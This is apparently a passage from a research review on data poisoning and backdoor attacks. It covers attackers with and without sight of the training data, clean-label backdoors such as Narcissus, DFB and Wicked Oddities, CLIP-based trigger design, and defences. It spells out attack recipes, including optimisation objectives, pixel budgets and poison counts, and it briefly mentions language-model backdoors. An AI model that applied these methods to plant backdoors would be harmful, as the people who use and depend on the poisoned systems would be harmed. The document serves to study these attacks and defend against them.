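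Suppose the victim in the worked case collects 100 times as many records. The standard deviation of the scores grows only tenfold, to 70, because random contributions partly cancel. The usual choice of λ also grows tenfold, to 320. The number of poison records may stay at 14, or grow to 1,400 if the attacker can maintain the same poison rate.

| What the victim does | Poison records | Success of an attacker who sees the data | Success of an attacker who doesn't |
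|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the original data | 14 | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| Collects 100 times as much and trains on all of it | 14 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Collects 100 times as much and trains on all of it | 1,400 | 100% | 100% |
| Collects 100 times as much and trains on a random 1% | 1,400 | About 2% | About 1% |

In the last row, the highest score in the full data is typically about 224, but on average only a hundredth of that, about 2, carries over to the records the victim picks. The rest of the score depends on the random choice, which the attacker can't see. The number of poison records also falls, to about 14.

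The victim does best to train on everything if the attacker can add only a fixed number of records, as in the games of Deng and colleagues. But when the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, training on everything lets even an attacker who picks a feature blindly succeed, because the poison grows faster than λ. Training on a random sample of the records defeats both attackers, but it discards 99% of the data and produces a model no more accurate than the original one.

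The general guarantee requires far more data than this. Blanc and Valiant's bound on m is proportional to n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴, where d is the number of ways the attacker could change an example and ε is the largest difference between the two attackers' success that the victim will accept. For n = 300, n⁴ alone is 8.1 billion. The theorem shows what is possible in principle. A particular problem may need much less data, but few victims could collect as much as the bound requires.

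### When the extra data is unavoidable

For some problems, the victim needs more data against an attacker who has seen the sample, whatever method it uses. Blanc and Valiant give an example in which the victim wants to estimate how many of M possible values occur, and the attacker can delete some of the sample. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the victim needs about √M examples if the attacker hasn't seen the sample and about M if the attacker has. For a million possible values, that is about a thousand examples versus a million. A small sample gives information about the number of values mainly through repeats, which an attacker who sees the sample can delete.

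There is also a gap between data-oblivious and data-aware attackers when they can only add examples. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, studied how to decide whether measurements centre on zero or on some other point. In some cases, a victim who needs n examples against a data-oblivious attacker needs about n^(4/3) against a data-aware one, for instance more than 200,000 instead of 10,000. The two attackers are equally strong, however, when the task is to estimate where the centre lies. Canonne and colleagues also give evidence that the gap in the first task disappears if the victim can only use algorithms that run in a reasonable time. The method that exploits the attacker's ignorance is too slow for large problems.

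*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds almost no gap between the two attackers for another basic task, deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. The task requires comparable amounts of data against either attacker after a slight adjustment of the poison rate.

*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) describes a problem that a victim can solve when data-oblivious attackers add examples, but cannot solve with any amount of data when the attackers are data-aware. This is consistent with the equivalence, which requires more data as the number of possible examples grows, because that number is infinite here. Lechner and colleagues call the problem somewhat contrived, and real data on a computer can take only finitely many values.

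Attackers can also differ in which examples they can replace. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare an attacker who can replace a random selection of examples with one who sees the whole data set and chooses which to replace. If the distribution is fixed and a standard cryptographic assumption holds, the second attacker can be far more dangerous to any algorithm that runs in a reasonable time. The added danger comes from the power to remove chosen examples, not just from seeing the data. Outsiders who can only submit new examples don't have this power, so we can infer little from the result about what they would gain from a leak.

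### Is it worth keeping training data secret?

Deng and colleagues conclude that victims have a new reason to keep their training data private. Privacy usually benefits the people whose data it is and requires the data's users to give up time or accuracy, but here it would protect the users' models. Canonne and colleagues likewise call secret training data a potential partial defence against poisoning.

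Deng and colleagues reject the objection that this is security through obscurity, the practice of relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works. Security experts distrust that practice because designs tend to leak. Deng and colleagues reply that their attacker knows the algorithm and the distribution in full, and lacks only the outcome of a random draw. They compare this to cryptography, where everyone may know the cipher and only the randomly chosen key is secret.

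The comparison holds within their game, but a training set works poorly as a cryptographic key. A key is short, its owner can replace it after a leak, and nobody needs to read it. A hospital can't replace its patients' records, and its staff use them every day. Some training data, such as text and images from public websites, were never secret.

An attacker may learn what a private training set contains from an employee or data supplier who has a copy, and a trained model can reveal whether a particular record was in its training set. Encryption doesn't remove the problem, because the victim has to decrypt the data to train on them. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) describes this weakness in systems where many devices jointly train a model and each keeps its own data. An attacker who has taken over one device can read its data during training, even if they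 are encrypted in storage. This reveals only one participant's share, so the attacker becomes partially aware.

A partial leak also does more harm to a training set than to a strong cryptographic key. If half of a 256-bit key leaks, guessing the other 128 bits is still infeasible. In the worked example, seeing half of the training records reduces the number of poison records an attacker typically needs from 32 to 16, and seeing all of the training records would reduce it to 10.

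Even perfect secrecy about the training data may only increase the number of poison records an attacker needs. In the worked case, an attacker who sees none of the data fails with 14 poison records but can add almost any feature with 44. This increase may not prevent the attack, because someone who can send a victim 14 records can often send 44.

Secrecy helps even less against an attacker who wants to add one particular feature. In the games of Deng and colleagues, any change in the selected features counts as a win, so an attacker who has seen the data can look for the easiest change. The drug company in their example would presumably care about the measurement connected with its own medicine. In the worked case, adding a given feature usually takes between 25 and 39 records, whether or not the company has seen the data. Seeing the data would tell the company the exact number, but it could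 instead send 44 records without seeing the data. Secrecy also doesn't help against poison that works on almost any sample, as some poison for language models does across large text collections.

Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data do not give much more robustness than public data, which is nearly the opposite of what Deng and colleagues conclude. They assume that the victim can collect enough data to train on a small random part of it. A victim with 187 patient records can't do that, so secrecy may be the only one of the two defences available. The gene experiments suggest that secrecy would have some effect in that case, at least against attackers who don't mind which gene they add.

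When data are plentiful, choosing the training examples at random fits the comparison with cryptography better than hiding them. The victim can choose after the attacker has sent the poison, and choose again each time the model is retrained, so the full data set doesn't need to be secret. Differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any one example can change the model, doesn't need secret data either. Deng and colleagues note that its protection against poisoning holds even if the attacker has seen the whole training set.

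A victim also cannot reliably tell whether the data are still secret, so a defence that works only against data-oblivious attackers could fail without warning. Researchers still test defences against attackers who have seen all the training data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) assumes a worst-case attacker who knows the training data, the features and the model, but not which defence the victim has chosen.

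## Backdoors made from one class and public images, 2022 to 2024

An attacker who supplies part of a training set knows that part even if the rest is secret. In a face recognition system, for example, each user sends in photographs of their own face and never sees anyone else's. A malicious user therefore knows one class completely but may not know how many others there are. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed that such an attacker can plant a backdoor with very few clean-label poisons, using public images in place of the classes they can't see.

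### Why clean-label backdoors needed every class

The simplest backdoor attack adds a trigger to images and mislabels them, so anyone checking the data would notice cats labelled "bird". A clean-label attacker adds the trigger only to correctly labelled bird images, but this works much less well because the model can already recognise birds by their feathers and wings.

Suppose training raises the "bird" score of every image labelled "bird" to 5. If a cat image with the trigger is mislabelled "bird", the cat's natural features add almost nothing to that score, so the trigger has to supply nearly all 5 points. If the trigger is added to an ordinary bird image instead, the bird's natural features can supply the 5 points, so training tends to give the trigger little weight.

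An attacker can make up for this by poisoning many images. On CIFAR-10, the three clean-label attacks that Zeng and colleagues compared with their own all passed 90% success when 70% of the bird images carried the trigger. But the victim model's accuracy on clean bird images then fell from 94% to about 85%, a drop the victim would notice by comparing accuracy across classes.

Earlier attacks reduced the amount of poison needed, but all required data from other classes. In the Label-Consistent attack, the attacker first makes the birds harder to recognise, either by blending in features of other classes or by making small changes that confuse a trained classifier. In the Hidden Trigger attack, the attacker alters a bird picture until its features match those of, say, a dog picture carrying the trigger. This requires dog pictures and a feature extractor that works well on both classes. Sleeper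 Agent, the gradient-matching attack of Souri and colleagues, uses a surrogate model trained on the whole training set.

The trigger in all of these attacks is arbitrary. A coloured patch has nothing to do with a bird, and Zeng and colleagues argue that this is why the model needs so many examples to connect the two.

### A pattern typical of the class

In the Narcissus attack, the attacker designs the trigger to suit the target class. Write f for the surrogate model, B for the attacker's images of the target class t, and δ for a pattern the size of a whole image. The attacker chooses δ to minimise

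Σ L(f(x + δ), t), summed over the images x in B,

while changing no pixel by more than 16/255, or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss L is low when the surrogate is confident that an image belongs to class t. Because the attacker adds the same pattern to every image, it has to contain something that makes birds in general look more typical of birds.

The full attack has five steps:

1. The attacker trains the surrogate on public out-of-distribution data, meaning public images for a related task whose classes do not occur in the victim's data.
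2. The attacker fine-tunes the surrogate on target-class images for five rounds.
3. The attacker optimises the pattern for 1,000 steps.
4. The attacker adds the pattern to a few randomly chosen target-class images, keeps their correct labels and sends them to the victim.
5. Once the victim's model is in use, the attacker multiplies the pattern by three and adds it to any image that the model should classify as the target.

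Fine-tuning works best when it is short. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 86% with no fine-tuning, 97% with five rounds and 84% with fifteen. Zeng and colleagues suggest that too much fine-tuning raises the surrogate's confidence on the target-class images so high that the pattern can add little to it. Training the surrogate on the public and target-class images together works about as well, but requires a new surrogate for each target class.

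Zeng and colleagues say the pattern points towards the inside of the target class. They say this direction depends mainly on where the class's own images lie, and much less on the boundaries with other classes, which the attacker can't know.

A toy model with two features, the first of which measures feathers, shows how this could work. The model assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. Birds average (4, 0). The victim's other classes are cats at (0, 3) and trucks at (0, −3), so their average is (0, 0), and the direction from there to the birds is (4, 0). In place of cats and trucks, the attacker has only violins at (0, 2) and bridges at (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0.5), which gives the direction (4, −0.5), only 7 degrees off. Violins and bridges would not help an attacker who wanted the model to classify cats as trucks.

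The toy model also shows how the wrong public images could make the attack fail. If the attacker's public classes were parrots at (4, 2) and penguins at (4, −1), the direction would be (0, −0.5). A pattern made this way would contain no feathers and would not make the victim's model classify a truck as a bird. The public classes need to differ from the target class in roughly the same way as the victim's other classes do, even if they aren't the same classes.

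### Results with three substitute sets

| Victim's data | Target class | Public images | Poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Bird | Tiny-ImageNet, small photographs in 200 classes | 25 of 50,000 | 97.36% |
| PubFig (faces of 83 public figures) | Miley Cyrus | CelebA, photographs of other celebrities | 3 of 12,454 | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | Bullfrog | Caltech-256, photographs of objects | 50 of 100,000 | 85.81% |

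The poison rates on the three data sets were 0.05%, 0.024% and 0.05%. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. No other clean-label attack in the comparison succeeded more than 6% of the time on any of the data sets, although several used the victim's whole training set.

That comparison makes the other attacks look weaker than they are, because they usually use much higher poison rates, mostly between 5% and 20% according to Zeng and colleagues. Sleeper Agent succeeded 6% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisons, but Souri and colleagues had reported 85% success at a poison rate of 1%, which is 500 images. The advantage of Narcissus is that it did with 25 images what the three attacks mentioned above did with 3,500.

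The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture either. Zeng and colleagues tried all nine combinations of three networks as surrogate and victim on CIFAR-10, and success rates ranged from 82% to 100%. The best surrogate was the network with the highest accuracy on ordinary images, whether or not the victim used the same one. This fits their explanation, since a more accurate network should better capture the features typical of a bird.

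The face experiment needed the least poison. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the pictures and to the similarity of face images, which makes it easier to find a pattern that belongs to one person. The public images also closely matched the victim's training data, because both data sets contain only celebrities' faces. The three experiments differ in too many ways to show how much the choice of public images mattered.

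### What came from the victim's own data

The public images and the victim's data had no class names in common, but their subjects overlapped. Tiny-ImageNet has classes for geese, albatrosses and king penguins, so the surrogate had probably learned a good deal about birds before it was given any of the victim's bird images.

When Zeng and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and used a surrogate trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, the attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 85.88% of the time. The surrogate had seen none of the victim's images. The attacker still needed bird images, however, because the pattern is optimised over images of the target class and then added to some of them.

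Those bird images came from the victim's training set. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 of them, so an attacker who holds the whole class has 10% of the victim's data, and those images make up about 5% of the attacker's data. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 500 bullfrog images are 0.5% of the victim's data.

How unrealistic this is depends on who supplies the class. A user of a face recognition system may supply every photograph of their own face, in which case the clean training data all comes from other people and the user sees none of it. A contributor to a general collection of bird photographs has only their own, perhaps taken with a different camera or in a different country, while the victim has thousands of others. Zeng and colleagues did not test an attacker who has only a separate sample of the target class.

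Later results suggest that Narcissus needs images of the target class. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) made Narcissus triggers for new data sets to test a defence. Triggers optimised on target-class images worked, but triggers optimised to make public images resemble the target class succeeded only about 2% of the time.

Another limit is that the attacker triples the strength of the pattern when using the backdoor, changing pixels by up to 48/255, or 0.19, which is more than a victim would accept in training images. Zeng and colleagues reply that people inspect inputs to a working model less carefully, especially when it has to respond at once, as in a self-driving car. Several of the other attacks also used stronger triggers at this stage, including small patches that replace pixels completely. Zeng and colleagues say that strengthening the pattern raises the success rate,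 but they don't report how well the original pattern works on digital images.

They did leave out this step in a physical demonstration. They optimised a small square pattern to survive rotation, colour changes and different positions, and poisoned 50 bullfrog images with it. When they showed the pattern on a phone screen next to ordinary objects, the model labelled the scene "bullfrog". They provided a video as evidence but reported no success rate.

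### Designing the trigger without the victim's images

*DFB* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) designs the trigger without the victim's target-class images. The attacker knows only that the victim's model will recognise, for example, frogs, and finds other pictures of frogs.

The attacker splits a public data set into two groups, frogs and everything else, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The attacker then trains a second network to produce a faint pattern for each frog picture that makes the classifier label it as not a frog. The attacker can use the most effective pattern on every poisoned image, or have the network make a new one for each image.

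DFB's pattern makes frogs look less like frogs, the opposite of what Narcissus does with birds. It hides natural features that would have supplied the 5 points in the earlier example, so training has to give weight to the pattern itself. To check that the pattern hides these features, Ma and colleagues added it to frog images and gave them to a model trained on clean CIFAR-10. The average loss rose from 0.0009 to 0.84, which corresponds to the model's confidence falling from 99.9% to about 43%. An ordinary pasted patch lowered confidence only to about 95%.

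| Victim's data | Substitute data | Poison | Success with one fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 50 of 50,000 | 98.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 25 of 100,000 | 77.8% |
| TSRD (Chinese traffic signs) | GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 20 of 4,173 | 73.4% |

Making a new pattern for each image gave slightly lower rates. Label-Consistent, which had access to the training data, reached 16% on CIFAR-10 and less than 3% on the other two datasets.

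Ma and colleagues call their substitute data public and out-of-distribution, but it includes a disjoint substitute for the target class, such as tree frogs for frogs or a German speed limit sign for a Chinese one. This similarity seems to matter, because patterns made from Tiny-ImageNet had no significant effect on the traffic signs.

Ma and colleagues also made the poison by adding the pattern to images from the victim's training set, although their attacker supposedly has no access to it. A real attacker would add the pattern to their own frog pictures. This might work just as well with a fixed pattern, but Ma and colleagues didn't try it. They also strengthened the pattern at test time, by an amount they don't specify. They didn't design a version of the trigger with the victim's own frogs, so their results can't show how much the attacker lost by designing it with other frogs.

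### Choosing which images to poison

An attacker who has data from one class can also make an existing trigger more effective by choosing which images to put it on. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2024) selects "hard" examples, meaning images that don't resemble the rest of their class. For example, the natural features of an odd photograph of an airplane may be only weak evidence that it belongs to the airplane class, so the model learns to rely more on the trigger.

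Researchers had previously found hard examples by training a surrogate on the victim's whole data set and seeing which images it struggled with. Nguyen and colleagues replace this with two methods that use one class:

- The attacker computes features for every image in the class with a ready-made network. The score of an image is its average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours, and the attacker poisons the images with the highest scores.
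- The attacker trains a surrogate to distinguish the class from public images and poisons the images with the highest loss.

The first method needs neither training nor public images. Later attackers used CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on captioned images, in a similar way.

The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned 250 of the 5,000 airplane images and the victim trained a ResNet-18. The poisoned images made up 5% of the class and 0.5% of the training set. The triggers are a checkerboard patch, a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image, and faint stripes.

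| How the attacker chose the 250 images | Patch | Faint picture | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 31% | 29% | 50% |
| Ready-made network, trained without labels | 86% | 45% | 76% |
| Ready-made network, trained with labels | 90% | 48% | 82% |
| Surrogate: airplanes against all public images | 82% | 43% | 73% |
| Surrogate: airplanes and 200 public classes | 76% | 43% | 65% |

Merging the public images into one class worked a little better for two of the three triggers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a surrogate that also has to distinguish 200 public classes focuses less on the target class.

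The gains were much smaller on German traffic signs, which look very different from the photographs used to train the ready-made networks and surrogates. With stripes on 5% of the target class, choosing examples at random gave 48%, and choosing them with the ready-made network trained without labels gave 55%. The surrogate with 200 public classes gave only 44%, which suggests that poorly matched public images can lead the attacker to choose worse examples than random choice would.

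Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attacker who holds only part of the target class. With the striped trigger and a poison rate of 5% of the class, the ready-made network trained without labels gave these results:

| Share of the airplanes the attacker holds | Random choice | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.27% | 68.92% |
| 100% | 50.28% | 76.35% |

An attacker with fewer images has fewer odd ones to choose from. To poison 250 images, an attacker with the whole class can use the oddest twentieth, while one with 1,000 airplanes has to use the oddest quarter. But some of the seven-point loss for hard examples may be due to chance, because it is only slightly larger than the five-point gap for random choice. That gap must be due to chance, since a random 250 images from a random fifth of the class are no different from a random 250 from all of it.

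### Re-tests of Narcissus

Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10 with the original number of poisons, 25. Averaged over three runs, it succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 97% in the original test. They don't explain the difference. The target class may be one reason, since their other CIFAR-10 tests targeted airplanes and Zeng and colleagues had targeted birds. When Nguyen and colleagues put the same pattern on 25 hard examples, success rose to 90%, and with 25 easy examples it fell to 13%.

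The original experiments don't show how much of the attack's success comes from the pattern alone. A strong pattern that looks typical of birds might fool even a model that nobody has poisoned. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, but they may have measured it without the pattern, because such a model would mistake about that share of ordinary images for birds anyway. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the pattern plus 25 poisons badly chosen from easy examples gave only 13%, so the pattern alone probably contributed little there.

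Arazzi and Nocera had more trouble reproducing the attack on other data. They used CIFAR-10 as the public images and attacked models trained on CIFAR-100 and on German traffic signs. The original objective, minimising the loss, gave a success rate of about 0.1%, because the surrogate already classified the target images correctly and optimising the pattern could barely lower the loss. They switched to maximising the surrogate's raw score for the target class, which raised the success rate to 23% at about the original strength. They then doubled the strength and still multiplied the pattern by three at test time, so pixels could change by more than a third of their full range.

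| Victim's network | CIFAR-100 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 55% |
| VGG-19 | 97% | 38% |
| DenseNet | 94% | 81% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 1% | 94% |

On the three convolutional networks, the attack worked better when the public images came from a similar source. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same large collection of small photographs, while CIFAR-10 contains no traffic signs. The transformer showed the opposite pattern, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 20%. The amount of poison is hard to compare with the original. Arazzi and Nocera use a default poison rate of 20%, which can't refer to the whole training set here, since one class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100.

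The tests of *SAGE*, a defence from 2026, used the original code for both Narcissus and Wicked Oddities. With 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, Narcissus succeeded 91% of the time and the three Wicked Oddities triggers 90% to 94%. For one of those triggers, the faint picture, Nguyen and colleagues had reported only 53% to 61% with ready-made networks and the same amount of poison. The success of these attacks evidently varies a lot with the target class and the victim's training settings, and attackers who can't see the victim's data usually can't see those settings either.

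### Defences

Zeng and colleagues tried five defences against Narcissus. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class, and flags the class if the pattern is unusually small. This suits small patches, but the Narcissus pattern covers the whole image, and no class stood out. Pruning neurons that clean images don't use and then retraining lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to about 91%. A method that repeatedly finds and unlearns suspicious patterns gave erratic results, and began to remove natural features of the classes before it had removed the trigger.

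A detector that looks for fine-grained noise caught every poisoned image. Zeng and colleagues then smoothed the pattern, and the detector caught 59%. The smoothed attack succeeded 90% of the time but used 400 poisoned images, sixteen times as many as the original.

Newer defences do better, at least when there are more poisoned images to find. *SAGE* compared five methods that remove suspicious images before training.

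| Defence | Narcissus: success | Narcissus: clean accuracy | Wicked Oddities: success | Wicked Oddities: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 95% | 90–94% | 95% |
| SAGE | 13% | 93% | 27–46% | 94–95% |
| Activation Clustering | 4% | 90% | 89–94% | 94–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56–90% | 94% |
| Confusion Training | 10% | 91% | 57–81% | 94–95% |
| FLARE | 5% | 54% | 7–10% | 46–55% |

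SAGE needs 22 expert-checked images, two of them poisoned, and removes training images that resemble those two. With 500 poisons, an inspector picking images at random would have to check about 200 to find two. With the 25 poisons of the original Narcissus attack, the inspector would have to check about 4,000, even if they recognised every poison. *SAGE* cites a test in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind.

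Other researchers have also tested defences against much more poison than Narcissus needs. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) includes Narcissus among ten attacks, with a default poison rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10 that would be every image in the target class, or 200 times the original amount. Success at that rate is little evidence of how a defence would perform against 25 poisoned images, which could be easier to neutralise or harder to find.

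Arazzi and Nocera considered victims who have only the finished model and some clean images. They tried four methods of identifying the target class on CIFAR-10 models with a Narcissus backdoor, and none ranked the right class first on more than one of the four networks. Once they knew the class, they could mostly remove the backdoor by reconstructing a trigger for that class, adding it to 2,000 clean images with correct labels, and training a small add-on to the network on these images. On the three convolutional networks, this reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to under 9% and lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

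Doing the same for all ten classes at once lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 22 points. Arazzi and Nocera instead shortlisted two to four suspicious classes and used images with the trigger to test which removal stopped the backdoor. This worked for three of the four networks. On VGG-19, the shortlist did not include the right class, and the attack still succeeded 76% of the time after the repair.

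## General-purpose models in place of the victim's data, 2023 to 2026

Narcissus suits an attacker who supplies a whole class of the victim's data. But many victims pool data from several sources, and an attacker who controls one source may have a few images of every class, many images of one class, or images that look different from the rest. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested all three situations in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*. They also used CLIP, a public model that matches images to text, in place of the surrogate model that earlier attackers had trained on the victim's data.

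### Three limits on the attacker

| Limit | What the attacker has | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A small sample of the same kind of data as the victim's | They reduced the number of poisoned images |
| Class | Images from only some of the victim's classes | They kept the number of poisoned images fixed and took them from fewer classes |
| Domain | Images from a different kind of source | They replaced CIFAR-10 images with images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs |

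Under the first two limits, all of the attacker's images come from the victim's collection, but they may be a tiny share of it. Under the strictest version of the domain limit, the two sets have no images in common.

Li and colleagues first tried three existing triggers on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the target class. BadNets is a 2 × 2 pixel patch. Blended mixes a fixed picture into the whole image at 15% strength. The third trigger, included only for comparison, is a faint pattern optimised on a model trained on all the victim's data, which the attacker in this scenario couldn't have.

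They labelled every poisoned image "airplane", whatever it showed. Except when the attacker had only airplanes, the poison was therefore not clean-label.

### How much each limit costs

Under the number limit, success fell as the attacker poisoned fewer images, especially with Blended. The drop shows the effect of using less poison. It doesn't measure how much seeing the clean training data helps, because an attacker can paste a patch or blend in a picture without looking at the victim's other images.

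The loss can also be very small. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) tested an attacker who had access to 10%, 5% or 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and put a BadNets patch on a tenth of those.

| Share of the victim's data within reach | Poisoned images | Success without defences | Success against three defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 99.9% | 1.2–2.7% |
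| 5% | 250 | 98.4% | 0.9–1.4% |
| 1% | 50 | 97.2% | 0.5–2.2% |

Using a tenth as much poison lowered the attack's success rate by less than three percentage points, while any one of the defences stopped nearly every attack. He et al. raised the success rate against the defences to between 7% and 16% by poisoning images that a surrogate model could not easily distinguish from the target class. They describe this surrogate as trained on the clean training set, so an attacker without access to that data would need a substitute for it.

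The class limit is more informative because the amount of poison stays the same. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 poisoned images, the attack succeeded less often as Li and colleagues drew the images from fewer classes. It succeeded even less often when all 1,000 came from one class other than the target, and least often when that class was airplanes.

How much the attack's success rate falls depends on the trigger. In a later test on satellite photographs, BadNets succeeded 92% of the time when the poisoned images came from all classes and 69% when they came from one wrong class. Blended fell from 80% to 33%. The victim had 1,050 training images in 21 classes, and the poison rate was 5%, or about 52 images. An attacker using only one class therefore needed roughly as many images as the victim had in a whole class.

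To test the domain limit, Li and colleagues trained the victim on CIFAR-10 and took a growing share of the 1,000 poisoned images from ImageNet. The attack became less successful as that share rose, but even with all 1,000 images from ImageNet, it consistently did better than with 1,000 images from a single wrong CIFAR-10 class. An outsider with a varied public collection and none of the victim's data may therefore do better than a supplier who has all of one of the victim's classes, at least if the victim doesn't check labels.

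Li and colleagues define a change of domain as a change in how the same class looks, such as cars in ImageNet compared with cars in CIFAR-10. In their main experiments, however, they took the attacker's images from ImageNet classes outside a 50-class subset. When the victim trained on that subset, both parties' images came from ImageNet, so they were testing a change of class rather than a change of domain.

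### Does the model mix the trigger with the rest of the image?

Li and colleagues give the same explanation for all three losses. A network uses every feature that helps it predict a label, so it learns the trigger together with the ordinary content of the poisoned images, which they call "entanglement." If those images all show cars, the network partly learns that a car with the patch is an airplane. The backdoor works less well on a dog with the patch because the dog lacks the car features. Li and colleagues support this explanation with three observations.

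BadNets and Blended do about equally well without limits, but Blended loses more when limits apply. Li and colleagues argue that Blended's trigger, itself an ordinary picture, resembles the images' content and mixes with it more easily. The satellite results show the same difference. However, the triggers also differ in strength. BadNets' small patch replaces a few pixels completely, while Blended's picture is spread across the whole image at 15% strength, and a fainter signal may need more examples.

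Blended's losses under the number limit also don't fit the explanation well. In that test, the poisoned images come from the same classes as the images on which the attacker later uses the trigger. Li and colleagues say that in this case ordinary content and the trigger appear together both in training and in use. A mismatch in content therefore can't be what lowers Blended's success in that test.

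Their second observation is that, with 1,000 poisoned images, the attack succeeds most often when the images come from all classes, less often when they come from one wrong class, and least often when they come from the target class. The target class does worst because an airplane's own features already account for its label. Mixing would produce the gap between all classes and one wrong class, but that gap could also have another cause.

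In a toy model, an image scores 5 for its own class and 0 for every other class. The attacker puts the trigger on cars and labels them "airplane". Each training step makes the trigger raise the "airplane" score and lower the "car" score by about the same amount. Suppose training stops when the trigger adds 5 to "airplane" and subtracts 5 from "car". A car with the trigger now scores 5 for "airplane" and 0 for "car", so the attack works. A dog with the trigger scores 5 for both "airplane" and "dog", so the attack may fail.

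If the poison included every class, the model would also learn to lower the "dog" score when the trigger is present. The trigger has exactly the same effect on every image in this model, so no mixing occurs. The attack fails on dogs because the poison contained no dog images from which the model could learn to lower that score.

The toy model also fits the ImageNet result. Varied photographs resemble different CIFAR-10 classes, so training on them would lower several scores, while training on cars lowers only one. If mixing were the only factor, ImageNet images should do worse than CIFAR-10 cars, because they look less like the images the attacker wants to misclassify. Li and colleagues propose the diversity of the poisoned images as a second important factor and advise attackers to consider it.

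The third observation comes from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. The highlighted areas differed greatly between images with the same patch, which suggests that the model used more than the patch. But the comparison covers only a few images from one kind of attack, and it doesn't show that the effect was stronger when the attacker had less data.

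Some of the loss with ImageNet images could have another cause. If every ImageNet picture in the training set carries the trigger and the label "airplane", the model can learn to label pictures that look like ImageNet's "airplane" and give the trigger little weight. An attacker might prevent this by also sending clean ImageNet pictures with correct labels, much as clean lists of numbers strengthened the language-model backdoor of Clarke and colleagues.

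### Erasing the ordinary content with CLIP

If an image's ordinary content competes with the trigger, the attacker can try to remove that content. An attacker with the victim's data could train a classifier on them and alter each image until the classifier can no longer recognize what it shows. Li and colleagues alter images in the same way but use CLIP as the classifier, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. CLIP turns images and text into lists of features that are close together when the text describes the image.

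To use CLIP as a classifier, the attacker writes a caption for each of the victim's C classes, such as "a photo of a dog". Write I(x) for the features of image x and T_j for the features of caption j. The score for class j is

p_j(x) = cos(I(x), T_j) / Σ_k cos(I(x), T_k),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. The attacker then looks for the noise δ that minimises

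‖p(x + δ) − (1/C, …, 1/C)‖²,

while changing no pixel by more than 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, suppose a dog picture has a similarity of 0.3 to the dog caption and 0.2 to each of nine others. Its scores are 0.143 for "dog" and 0.095 for the rest, and the noise should bring them all to 0.1. The attacker adds the trigger as well and sends the image to the victim.

This takes 50 small steps per image. Erasing 500 images takes about a minute on one A100 data-centre graphics processor, and the attacker doesn't have to train any model.

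Li and colleagues also use CLIP to design two stronger triggers. The first is a single faint pattern that makes CLIP assign all the attacker's images to the target class when added to them. It resembles the Narcissus pattern, but the attacker finds it using CLIP and the name of the target class instead of a surrogate model fine-tuned on target-class images.

The second trigger doesn't depend on the target class. Write x and x′ for two different images. The attacker chooses the pattern δ that minimises

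−cos(I(x + δ), I(x′ + δ)) / cos(I(x + δ), I(x)),

averaged over the attacker's images. CLIP then produces similar features for any two images with the pattern, and different features for an image with and without it. The pattern becomes a stronger feature than whatever the image shows.

### What CLIP added

On CIFAR-100 with 750 poisoned images from all classes, BadNets succeeded 88% of the time and Blended 83%, compared with 98% for CLIP's target-class pattern and 99% for its contrast pattern. The CLIP triggers helped even when the attacker's images were of the same kind as the victim's.

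When the attacker had only the target class, erasing raised the success rates of the four triggers by 110% to 229%. The starting rates were low, since a rate that rises by 229% must start below 31%. Li and colleagues describe their results in this setting as poor. They also poisoned 500 images, the full size of a CIFAR-100 class. Doubling the limit on pixel changes to 16/255 raised success by more than 500% but made the noise more visible.

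Nguyen and colleagues argue that these results understate the danger from an attacker who has data from only one class. They poisoned 1,000 CIFAR-10 airplanes, as many as Li's group did, but didn't erase any image content. Their patch succeeded 78% of the time when they chose the airplanes at random and 99% when they chose unusual ones. Images that already look unlike the rest of their class seem to have a similar effect to images whose content the attacker has hidden.

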